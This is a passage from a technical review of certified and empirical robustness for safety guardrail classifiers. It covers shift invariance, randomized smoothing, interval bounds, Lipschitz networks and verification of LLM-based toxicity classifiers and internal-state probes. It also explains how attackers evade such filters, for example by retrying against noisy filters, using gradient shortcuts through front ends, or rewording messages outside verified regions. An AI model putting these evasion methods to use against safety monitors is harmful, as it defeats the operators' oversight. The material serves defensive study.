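| | Ordinary linear classifier | Shift-invariant linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | the pixel where the dot is | the sum of all pixels, divided by √d |
| White dot | 1 | 1/√d |
| Black dot | −1 | −1/√d |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 1 | 1/√d |
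| The same for a 32×32 image | 1 | 0.03 |
| Shortest edit that reaches the boundary | erase the dot | darken every pixel by 1/1,024 |

A change of 1/1,024 is about an eighth of one shade. Ordinary image files cannot store a change that small, but darkening 128 of the 1,024 pixels by a full shade has the same effect, and the white dot is still clearly visible. The problem is worse for larger images. At 224×224 pixels, the distance is 0.004.

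Singla and colleagues also prove that infinitely wide two-layer neural networks end up with the same boundaries. In trained networks of ordinary width, they measured distances close to 1 without shift invariance and close to 1/√d with it.

The scattering transform has this weakness too if its window covers the whole image and the image wraps around at the edges. The two dots differ only in sign, which the absolute values remove, so only the plain average distinguishes them. Darkening every pixel of the white-dot image by 2/d gives it the same average as the black-dot image and leaves its wavelet outputs unchanged. The two images then have identical scattering outputs, so no g can separate them. For a 32×32 image, this edit has a length of 0.06.

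A smaller window reduces the problem, since one dot has more influence on a local average. Leaving out the plain average would make the two dots indistinguishable from the start. It would also make any photograph indistinguishable from its negative. That may be acceptable in a safety classifier, because the negative of a violent photo is usually still violent.

### How much of the loss is due to invariance

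Most of the fall from 1 to 0.03 comes from averaging. A white dot and a black dot in different places are √2 apart, so no shift-invariant rule can keep both images more than √2/2, or about 0.71, from the boundary. A simple nonlinear rule reaches that distance by checking whether the brightest or the darkest pixel is further from grey. To fool it, an attacker has to fade the white dot to half strength and add an equally strong dark dot.

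This rule is a small case of max filtering, which Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Group-invariant max filtering*. A max filter compares the image with a template in every position and keeps only the best match. They prove that almost any choice of 2d templates, where d is the number of pixels, gives different outputs for any two images that are not shifted copies of each other. Some max filters are also stable to warps, much like the scattering transform. A 32×32 grey image needs 2,048 templates, each compared in 1,024 positions, which takes about two billion multiplications if done directly. Faster methods exist, but they still need much more computation than a character table.

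Giving two images different outputs is not enough if those outputs are almost the same. Cahill, Iverson and Mixon (2023), in *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory*, therefore study the distortion of an invariant front end. They measure the distance between two images after aligning them as well as possible. The distortion is the largest factor by which the front end stretches that distance, divided by the smallest. With a distortion of 2, a classifier that picks the nearer of the two outputs would keep at least half of the 0.71 in the dot example.

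The best possible distortion is known for only a few kinds of symmetry, which Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2026) list in *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory*. The list does not include shifts of an image. For swapping an image with its negative, the best possible distortion is √2, or about 1.41, and max filters alone reach 1.66. *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups* (2026) gives a more general result, that an invariant map has finite, though possibly very large, distortion if it is continuous and piecewise linear, scales with its input and separates all images that differ by more than the symmetry. Many invariant neural networks meet the first conditions.

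### Shift invariance in real networks

Singla and colleagues found the same pattern outside the dot example. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, fully shift-invariant networks had about the same clean accuracy as fully connected networks, which have no built-in invariance, but lost more accuracy under attack. In their best-controlled test, the networks differed only in how much of the image they copied around its border. Copying more of it raised the share of decisions that survived a random shift from 18% to 98%, but made the networks less robust. On larger photo collections, AlexNet and vision transformers were less shift-invariant and more robust than ResNets, but this is much weaker evidence because the architectures differ in many other ways.

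The attacks in these tests added noise but did not shift the image. The fully connected networks kept their decision under only 16 to 21% of random shifts, so an attacker could often have fooled them by shifting the image, which anyone who uploads a photo can do. If attackers can use shifts, a safety classifier would probably lose more than it gained by giving up the invariance.

Shift invariance can also make a classifier harder to fool, depending on the data. On artificial data made of random patterns, with 50 patterns per class, attacks needed an average edit of 0.113 to fool a fully connected network and only 0.033 to fool a shift-invariant one. When waves of different frequencies replaced the random patterns, attacks needed 0.129 for the fully connected network and 0.272 for the shift-invariant one. Every shift of a wave is a mixture of the same sine and cosine, so its shifts vary in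 only two directions. The shifts of random patterns spread in every direction and leave a smaller margin between the classes. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that this smaller margin explains the lower robustness.

### When the invariance matches the task

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, argue that the definition of robustness should account for the task's symmetries. They measure the size of an edit after aligning the edited input with the original as closely as those symmetries allow. If shifts never change the correct label, a shifted copy therefore counts as unedited. If the classifier has the same symmetry, an existing certificate for all edits up to size 0.5, for example, also covers every such edit followed by any shift.

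This answers part of the objection from Tramèr and colleagues, because a matched invariance causes no invariance errors of its own, but the radius must still be small enough to exclude changes of meaning. The drawback that Singla and colleagues found remains, because the certificate covers more images but may have a smaller radius.

Designers also have to know the symmetry in advance. Rotation confuses a 6 with a 9 but is harmless for pictures of cell nuclei, as Schuchardt and colleagues point out. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) are more optimistic, arguing in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* that building in an object's true invariances makes it possible to have both robustness and accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on slightly rotated and shifted digits, the networks agreed with people more often on the edited digits, but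 those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

In experiments, building rotation symmetry into a network has helped against the edits that the symmetry covers. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested networks whose internal features turn along with the image. They found these networks significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photos.

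The evidence on added noise is mixed. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fully equivariant network kept 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard multi-step attack that changed each value by at most 0.01, or less than three shades. On versions of the photos with blur, fog and other damage, an attack of the same size left an ordinary network with 7.3% accuracy. Adding a rotation-equivariant branch raised that to 13.6%, but putting the equivariant layer before the ordinary ones instead, which is closer to where a front end sits, lowered it to 2.8%. When the attack could change each value by up to 0.03, close to the customary eight shades, every design scored below 1%.

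For text, the hard part is checking whether an invariance matches the task. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, includes edits that should preserve the correct answer, such as typos, and edits that should change it. A program can add typos to any message and keep the old label. Edits that change the answer are much harder to produce in bulk because each one needs a new label. Invariance errors are therefore more likely to go unmeasured.

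## Guarantees for a whole classifier

A fixed front end alone guarantees an unchanged decision only for edits that it removes completely. Every other edit changes the input to the learned part g, so a proof about the decision has to cover g as well. For images, researchers can now prove such guarantees even for large networks, but the guarantees hold only for small changes, and the methods reduce accuracy on unmodified images. These methods don't need a front end, but adding an exactly invariant one extends the guarantees to more edits.

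### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and takes a majority vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the strongest possible guarantee for this method with Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. The standard deviation σ is the strength of the noise.

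Suppose a classifier f labels a noisy copy of the image x "harmful" with probability p, and p is above ½. The smoothed classifier then answers "harmful" for x, and also for every image closer to x than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It gives the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell curve needs to have a share p of its area to the left. For p = 0.9 this number is 1.28, so σ = 0.25 gives a certified radius of 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. (With more than two classes, R is half of σ times the difference between Φ⁻¹ for the winner and Φ⁻¹ for the runner-up.)

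The proof considers the worst-case classifier. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and f labels 90% of the cloud "harmful". An attacker who moves the image moves the whole cloud with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the "harmful" vote falls fastest if the boundary between the two answers is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. A flat boundary with 90% of the cloud on one side is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.32. A move of 0.16 reduces the vote to 74%, and a move of 0.32 brings the centre to the boundary and ties the vote. Since this is the worst case, the decision is safe up to 0.32 for any classifier with the same p. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because f might have this flat boundary.

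The argument assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size and can include a front end.

On a 32×32 colour image, a certified radius of 0.32 covers a change of one shade in every value (a length of 0.22) but not two (0.43). Certifying a change of eight shades in every value (1.74) at the same p would require σ = 1.36. The noise would then have a standard deviation larger than the whole range from black to white, and p would be unlikely to stay at 0.9.

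Developers have to train f on noisy images, because these look unlike the clean images it would otherwise be trained on, and stronger noise lowers clean accuracy more. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% clean accuracy with σ = 0.25, and 49% of photos were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and 12% of photos were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 3. These radii are small for photos of 224×224 pixels, where a change of one shade in every value has a length of 1.52.

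### The cost in repeated runs

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so a program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most frequent answer.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that answer comes up.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the answer and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

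If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same answer, the bound on p is 0.897, which reduces the radius only from 0.320 to 0.316. The number of copies matters more when the vote is clear. Even a unanimous vote can't rule out that p is slightly below 1, and this limits the radius:

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p | Radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
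| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

In 2019, computing a certificate took 15 seconds for a 32×32 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photo. The runs are independent, so an operator can spread them over many processors, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

Classifying an image without certifying a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per photo and got 65% right, but the classifier abstained on 12%. An attacker can also provoke abstentions by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly tied. A safety classifier would have to treat abstentions as "harmful", so every ordinary abstention on innocent content would become a false alarm. A task with two categories should produce fewer abstentions than this one, which had 1,000, but the guardrail that Cunningham and colleagues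 describe flags only 0.05% of exchanges. Repeated runs would also be expensive. Anthropic's earlier guardrail added 23% to computing costs, so running it 100 times per check would cost about 23 times as much as the chatbot itself.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take many more runs. This seems too harsh. With 100,000 unanimous votes, reducing the chance of error to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 0.95 to 0.91, and doubling the runs restores it. The bigger problem is that smoothing needs so many runs to begin with. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast, but it replaces the network with a linear approximation around each input, so it is less clear that the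 guarantee holds for the network itself.

For text, a program can add Gaussian noise only to word embeddings, where swapping one word for another may be a large change.

### Interval bounds

Interval bounds suit a threat model in which the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. A program replaces each value with the range within ε of it, then calculates the possible range of every number in the network, layer by layer. If one number lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The image gets a certificate if the winning class still has the highest score in the worst case.

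The ranges are often far too wide, because the calculation treats the numbers as independent even though many depend on the same pixels. If a layer subtracts a number between 0.4 and 0.6 from an identical copy, the result is always 0, but the interval calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Exact methods avoid them, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*).

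Developers therefore train the network to keep the ranges narrow. De Palma notes that crude bounds work better for this than more precise ones, apparently because they change more smoothly during training. The best recent methods combine crude bounds with adversarial training (training on attacked images), then run a slower, exact verifier on the finished network.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report the best certified accuracy so far for standard networks under this threat model. They first trained a "teacher" on attacked images only, then a "student" of the same design that imitated the teacher and also kept its ranges narrow. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to eight shades in every value, they measured:

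| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73.6% | 53.7% |
| Accuracy under attack (upper bound on robust accuracy) | 42.0% | 36.7% |
| Certified accuracy (lower bound on robust accuracy) | about 0% | 35.8% |

The student's robust accuracy is therefore known to within one percentage point, while the teacher's could be anything up to 42%. The "about 0" means that the verifier could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The teacher may well be more robust than the student, since the attack was strong, but nobody can prove it. The student's clean accuracy is 20 points lower than the teacher's. With changes of two shades, the gap is 9.5 points, and the student reaches 79.2% clean and 65.1% certified accuracy. An operator who cares mainly about performance on real traffic might reasonably prefer the teacher in both cases.

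### Networks that never increase distances

The certified radius m/L is too small to be useful for ordinary networks because the known values of L are too large. Designers can avoid this problem by building g only from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. For example, multiplying by an orthogonal matrix preserves distances, and taking absolute values never increases them. A stack of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The network cannot increase its margin by scaling up all the scores, so a larger margin means a larger certified radius. A single run gives both the decision and the certificate. The scattering transform also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so designers can put it in front of such a network and keep the certificate.

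For years these networks were too small to do well on hard tasks. Hu and colleagues scaled them up to two billion parameters by adjusting the orthogonal matrices directly during training. Their network shifts some of its internal values one pixel left, right, up or down instead of using attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. The table, which uses Euclidean distances, compares it with the 2019 smoothing results.

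| Method | Images | Distance | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |

The CIFAR-10 figures depend on extra AI-generated training images. Without them, the best version reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy at distance 0.14. On ImageNet the loss in clean accuracy is still large, given that ResNet18, a far smaller ordinary network, gets about 70% right. Smoothing did better at distance 1.0 even with 2019 methods, but needed 100,000 runs per image. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes both approaches as the current leaders for Euclidean distances.

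A certificate for one type of change can offer weak protection against another. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents a Lipschitz network with 81.6% clean accuracy and 70.6% certified accuracy for changes within a distance of 0.14. Its accuracy fell to 21.0% under an attack that could change every value by up to eight shades, a total distance of up to 1.74. A network trained with interval bounds had only 52.0% clean accuracy but 35.7% accuracy under the same attack.

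Most guardrail classifiers are transformers, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at comparable distances. Several groups have replaced attention with variants that do have a finite Lipschitz constant, but so far this has helped more with stabilizing training than with certification.

### What a known invariance adds

If a classifier is exactly invariant to shifts, a certificate for small edits also covers those edits combined with any shift. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) proves the general rule. If a classifier is invariant to a set of transformations, a certificate for some set of inputs also covers their orbits, meaning all the inputs that the transformations can turn them into. This orbit-based certificate works for any exact invariance, including those of a front end, however the original certificate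 was proved. For example, if a normalizer replaces Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters, a guarantee against one typo in "paypal" also covers that typo combined with any number of Cyrillic look-alikes.

Their examples are point clouds, which are lists of coordinates such as a laser scanner produces. If an attacker moves two points on a line from 0 and 1 to 5.1 and 5.9, the edit has a length of 7.07. For a classifier that ignores shifts, only each point's difference from the average movement of 5 matters, which is 0.1 for one point and −0.1 for the other. Together, these differences have a length of 0.14, well within a radius of 0.32.

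Smoothing adds noise to the input, which could destroy the invariance. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that Gaussian smoothing preserves invariance to shifts, rotations, reflections and reordering of the points, because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction. Their proof does not extend to most other front ends. An image hash may be unchanged by a slight crop but still differ between noisy copies of the original and cropped images. Adding the noise after the front end, to a(x), avoids this problem. The vote then depends only on a(x), so the smoothed classifier keeps every invariance that a has. The radius limits how far a(x) may move, and if a has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the same radius holds for the image.

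Smoothing could help the scattering transform handle warps. A 1% enlargement moves the output too far for a certified radius of 0.05 but might fit within a smoothing radius of 0.32. A program can measure how far any given warp moves the output, so this does not require Mallat's unknown constant. However, noise with σ = 0.25 may drown out the faint wavelet outputs, which are the reason to use the transform.

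#### When a stronger certificate exists

The orbit-based certificate extends the ordinary radius. Schuchardt and Günnemann also derive the tight certificate, which is the strongest guarantee provable from p and the invariance together. The two certificates are identical for shifts, but the tight one is strictly stronger for rotations, except in trivial cases such as an edit that is only a rotation.

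The difference arises because the worst case in the smoothing proof is a flat boundary. A classifier that ignores shifts can still have a flat boundary, as long as shifts move inputs parallel to it. Rotations would carry inputs across a flat boundary, so a classifier that ignores rotations cannot have one, and its true worst case is milder.

The tight certificate's largest reported gain over the orbit-based one is against an attacker who enlarges or shrinks a point cloud. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the tight certificate covers edits up to a length of 0.73, compared with 0.4 for the orbit-based one. But this was for a cloud with a norm of 0.01, a fiftieth of the noise level, and the advantage shrinks as the cloud gets larger. The clouds in the two test collections had average norms of about 11 and 19, and classifiers stayed accurate only when the noise level was much lower than these norms.

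The tests on these collections, one of handwritten digits and one of 3D models, added random edits of length 0.1 and then rotated the result by up to 10 degrees. The ordinary certificate covered almost nothing once the rotation reached 2 degrees, while the orbit-based certificate covered nearly the same share at every angle. The tight certificate covered no samples that the orbit-based one had missed. A front-end designer can therefore get practically all of the benefit from the simpler orbit-based rule, which requires no new mathematics.

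### Proofs about guardrail classifiers

Kezins and colleagues limited their proofs to the last step of a guardrail classifier because, they say, interval bounds on a transformer become too loose to be informative. The transformer first reduces the whole message to a single list of numbers, h. The last step multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

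The three classifiers are built from BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, and Llama-3.1-8B, a larger one from Meta. A box around the 10,000 toxic messages is a range for each number in h. The coordinates were first rotated to make the boxes fit more tightly, which leaves all scores unchanged. Either one box covers all the messages, or separate boxes cover clusters of similar ones.

Checking one point is enough to verify a box. The score always rises with the weighted sum of the numbers, so it is lowest at the corner where every number with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and every number with a negative weight is at the top. If that corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box.

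For example, suppose two numbers have weights 2 and −1, with b = 0, and the first ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4. The worst corner of this box is (1, 4), where the weighted sum is −2 and the score is 0.12. At the centre, the sum is 2 and the score is 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the box fails the check because of that corner, even if no toxic message comes near it.

Every configuration failed this check at both thresholds that Kezins and colleagues tried. They argue that the failures do not come only from parts of the boxes that contain no messages, because some of the toxic messages used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070. The classifier did miss these messages, but a box that contains a missed message fails automatically. The proof therefore adds little to running the classifier on the 10,000 messages and reading the scores, which would have revealed the same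 misses.

A successful check would have been more informative, but it would not have ruled out evasion, because a reworded message can land outside the box, where the proof does not apply. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single box around 9,900 toxic messages contained only 23 of 100 new ones. A message falls outside if even one of its thousands of numbers is out of range.

Kezins and colleagues therefore also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic messages and calculated the share of each distribution that lies above the threshold, which they call the coverage. The table lists coverage alongside the ordinary test results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless messages. For GPT-2 and BERT, it also includes the lower threshold at which they caught all 100 toxic test messages. Llama-3.1-8B caught them all at its normal threshold.

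| Classifier | Threshold | Coverage | Toxic messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100 | 3 |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100 | 59 |

BERT's coverage is 100%, but the trade-off is that it flags more than half of the harmless messages. Coverage also matches the test results poorly. GPT-2 has the highest coverage at the normal thresholds and the worst test results, while Llama-3.1-8B caught every toxic message with a coverage of only 80%. The clouds probably describe only crudely where toxic messages lie, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, where the fit had to ignore correlations between the numbers. Coverage is also a probability for a point drawn at random from a cloud, whereas an attacker looks for the worst point.

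A failing corner doesn't necessarily give an attacker a message to send, because it may not correspond to any text. The proofs also don't cover the transformer, so they don't bound how far an edit to the message can move h.

This is nevertheless the closest evidence on monitors that read a model's internal state, such as Google's probes for Gemini. A linear probe has the same form as the last step here, so the one-point check applies to it unchanged, and it is just as hard to know which internal states an attacker can reach. However, Kezins and colleagues trained the transformer along with the last step, while a probe reads a model that developers trained for other purposes.

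A normalizer placed before the language model avoids these difficulties for the edits it removes, because those edits no longer change the model's internal state. The model must receive the normalized text, which may matter to users who write in several scripts.

### Certificates for wrong decisions

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object in *Position*, a paper on the limits of certified robustness, that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of decision but does not establish that the decision is right. They imagine a classifier that gives the same answer for every input with probability p = 0.75. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 would certify every image at a radius of 0.17, even though the classifier is worthless.

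If an attacker moves a violent image beyond its certified radius and into the "harmless" region, the altered image may also get its own certificate for the wrong answer. An operator who sees only the altered image cannot tell whether its certificate applies to a correct decision or a successful evasion. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use published radii to rule out where to search, and they warn that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other defenses.

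Brau and colleagues agree that a certificate shows only that a decision is stable, and point out that proving the decision correct would require knowing the right answer in advance. Researchers' best answer to this limitation is certified accuracy, which counts an input only if the classifier gets it right and has a certificate for it. The constant classifier has a certificate for every input, but its certified accuracy is 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

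This answers the objection for anyone comparing classifiers on labelled data, and it fits the problem of evasion quite well. If 60% of the threats in a test set have a correct decision with a radius of 0.32, then no edit of that size will get any of those threats through, whatever method the attacker uses. This answer does not help with a single upload whose label nobody knows.

Certified accuracy needs adjusting for safety classifiers because harmful content is usually rare. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a filter that passes everything has a certified accuracy of 99% at any radius, but 0% on harmful content. Operators should therefore ask for the certified accuracy on harmful content alone, together with the false-alarm rate.

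## Experiments with fixed wavelet front ends on images

Mallat's theorems do not limit how sensitive the learned part of a classifier becomes during training, so only experiments can show whether a scattering transform makes the whole classifier harder to fool. In the most direct test, Su and Kempe (2023, *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*) put two fixed front ends before a small learned network and attacked both on CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten categories.

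### Two front ends and three attacks

One front end imitates the primary visual cortex, the first part of a primate's cortex to process what the eyes see. It applies hundreds of fixed filters, each a short wave with its own size and direction, much like the wavelets in a scattering transform. Its designers matched the mix of filters to measurements from monkeys. The front end then adds random noise to each output, with more noise on larger outputs, to mimic the irregular firing of real neurons.

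The other front end is an off-the-shelf scattering transform, which Su and Kempe tested without noise and with several kinds of noise. The simplest kind adds to every output a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.35.

Two learned convolutional layers and a final layer follow each front end and classify the image. The baseline is a similar network with three learned layers and no front end. Su and Kempe trained it on attacked images (adversarial training).

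The attacker may change every pixel value by up to eight shades. All the attacks use the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the classifier's error, and by how much.

- FGSM takes one step. It changes every value by the full eight shades in the harmful direction.
- PGD takes 20 steps of two shades, recalculates the gradient each time, and trims any change that exceeds eight shades.
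- AutoAttack is a standard bundle of stronger attacks, which Su and Kempe ran in a mode meant for models with noise.

Noise makes the gradient different every time, so Su and Kempe averaged ten gradients at each PGD step. They measured the following accuracies:

| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no front end | 58.1% | 33.9% | 31.5% | 26.2% |
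| Cortex model, no noise | 64.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Cortex model with its own noise | 58.7% | 18.1% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Scattering, no noise | 76.4% | 6.0% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Scattering, noise of 0.1 | 56.3% | 24.5% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering, noise of 0.2 | 46.1% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 39.9% |

Scattering alone had the best clean accuracy but almost no resistance to attack. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues had already used a simple gradient attack to fool a linear classifier on top of scattering outputs. They concluded that a Lipschitz constant of 1 was not enough to prevent such attacks.

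The cortex model also did badly, with 9.5% accuracy under PGD, slightly below the 10% that a constant answer would get. According to Su and Kempe, the model's designers had found it about as robust as an adversarially trained one because they used attacks a sixteenth of the usual size. Such attacks change each pixel value by half a brightness level, which is too little for an ordinary image file to store.

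### Why the lowest figure counts

Each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest bound is the one that matters. Scattering with noise beats adversarial training by almost 14 points under AutoAttack, but PGD fooled the model that uses noise of 0.2 on all but 24.8% of the photos. That model's robust accuracy is therefore at most 24.8%, even though AutoAttack failed to find the edits that PGD found.

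The advantage disappears when we take the lowest robust accuracy for each model. The adversarially trained network has 58.1% clean accuracy and at most 26.2% robust accuracy. Scattering with noise of 0.1 has 56.3% and at most 20.7%, and with noise of 0.2 it has 46.1% and at most 24.8%. Su and Kempe also tried noise of 0.15 and 0.35, and adversarial training was ahead on both measures there too. These results show no gain over adversarial training, but they don't prove that adversarial training is more robust, because the robust accuracies are all upper bounds.

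The true figures may be lower still. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend taking the best attack for each image. If, out of 100 photos, 21 survive one attack and 40 survive another, but only 15 survive both, robust accuracy is at most 15%, not 21%. Su and Kempe report only the total for each attack, so readers can't calculate this tighter bound.

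The paper's tables cover 14 models with noise and four without, across the main tests and the control experiments. AutoAttack left accuracy higher than PGD did for all 14 models with noise and lower for the other four. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks and should not do worse than plain PGD, so the noise was probably interfering with it.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) explains how this can happen. AutoAttack usually stops working on an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong once. That is enough for a classifier without noise, which always gives the same answer for the same image. With noise, the mistake may be luck and the next random draw may give the right answer, so a good attack has to continue until the classifier is wrong on most draws.

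The test used a classifier that applies random blurs, distortions and colour changes to several copies of each image and averages the resulting scores. The photos came from CIFAR-10, with changes of up to eight shades, and Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 16 shades.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
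| AutoAttack, standard mode | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Earlier attack that averages over random draws | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Their own attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

AutoAttack's mode for models with noise, which Su and Kempe used, did even worse on Imagenette, where it left accuracy at 88.6%. It lowered accuracy by less than half a point on a classifier whose real robust accuracy is at most 6.3%, so its results are useless as evidence of robustness.

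Sitawarin and colleagues strengthened their attack mainly by reducing the randomness in the gradients. The attack averages the network's raw scores over several draws before calculating the gradient, and it uses momentum so that random errors partly cancel across steps. Without momentum, it left accuracy on Imagenette at 51% instead of 6%. The attack also needed more than 1,000 steps before it stopped improving. Su and Kempe's PGD attack used 20 steps and no momentum, so even the accuracies of 20.7% and 24.8% are probably too high. *Stochastic Security* (2020) raises a related concern, that attackers and defenders usually average only 10 to 30 random draws, while its own noisy defense needed about 150 for a stable answer.

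### Noise or wavelets?

Without noise, both front ends failed completely, so the wavelets alone were not enough. To test whether noise alone was enough, Su and Kempe replaced the cortex model's filters with fixed random ones and added the same kinds of noise. PGD reduced accuracy to 0.1% or less in every case. They concluded that robustness required both the wavelets and the noise.

This control is weaker than it looks, because the same amount of noise can be faint next to one front end's outputs and overwhelming next to another's. The loss of clean accuracy gives a rough idea of how strong the noise was in practice:

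| Fixed front end | Clean accuracy without noise | With noise of 0.35 | PGD accuracy with noise of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex model | 64.4% | 63.0% | 0.01% |
| Random filters | 68.7% | 64.5% | 0.04% |
| Scattering | 76.4% | 36.0% | 23.0% |

The noise barely changed the accuracy of the first two classifiers but reduced the third's by more than half. A fair comparison would increase the noise for each front end until all of them lost the same amount of clean accuracy. It is unclear whether random filters with enough noise would then do as well as wavelets.

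The distribution of the noise matters as well as the amount. When Su and Kempe added noise proportional to each output of the scattering transform, clean accuracy fell to 58.6%, close to the 56.3% with uniform noise of 0.1. But accuracy under PGD was only 4.1%, compared with 20.7% with uniform noise. Uniform noise probably works better because it also covers faint outputs, which proportional noise barely changes.

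Noise has another drawback in a safety classifier. If it is new for each upload, a sender whose image is caught can try again. With a 20% chance of a miss on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts gets through 89% of the time. Sitawarin and colleagues say this threat model may be more realistic in some settings but do not test it. Averaging many draws per upload, as in randomized smoothing, would make the result depend less on chance but multiply the computation. The noise is also too weak for a smoothing certificate against changes of eight shades.

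These attacks changed only pixel values. Su and Kempe did not test small shifts or warps, where scattering has a proven advantage over raw pixels. The transform could be useful against those edits even though it failed here.

### Earlier front ends that failed

Other fixed front ends had also looked robust until someone attacked them properly. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one 2018 machine-learning conference whose designers claimed they could resist attackers with full knowledge of the system. Seven appeared robust because of what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense made the gradient useless without removing the edits that fool the classifier. Rounding does this because a rounded value usually stays the same when the input changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Random transformations also do this, as do very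 long calculations, in which gradients can shrink to nothing or explode. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially.

One of the broken defenses put standard image operations in front of an ordinary network. It cropped and rescaled photos, reduced the number of shades, applied JPEG compression, or rebuilt the picture from smoothed pixels or patches of clean images. The best versions had kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%, with the smallest edits that the defense's designers had considered. For operations without a usable gradient, each step of their attack works like this:

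1. Run the photo through the front end and the network as usual.
2. Calculate the gradient for the network alone, at the transformed photo.
3. Apply that gradient to the original photo, as if the front end had changed nothing.

This shortcut is only an approximation, but it works well enough over many steps because a compressed photo looks so much like the original. It would not work for a scattering transform, whose outputs don't look like a photo. An attacker doesn't need the shortcut there, however, because they can calculate the transform's gradient directly, and the gradient is not obscured unless someone adds noise.

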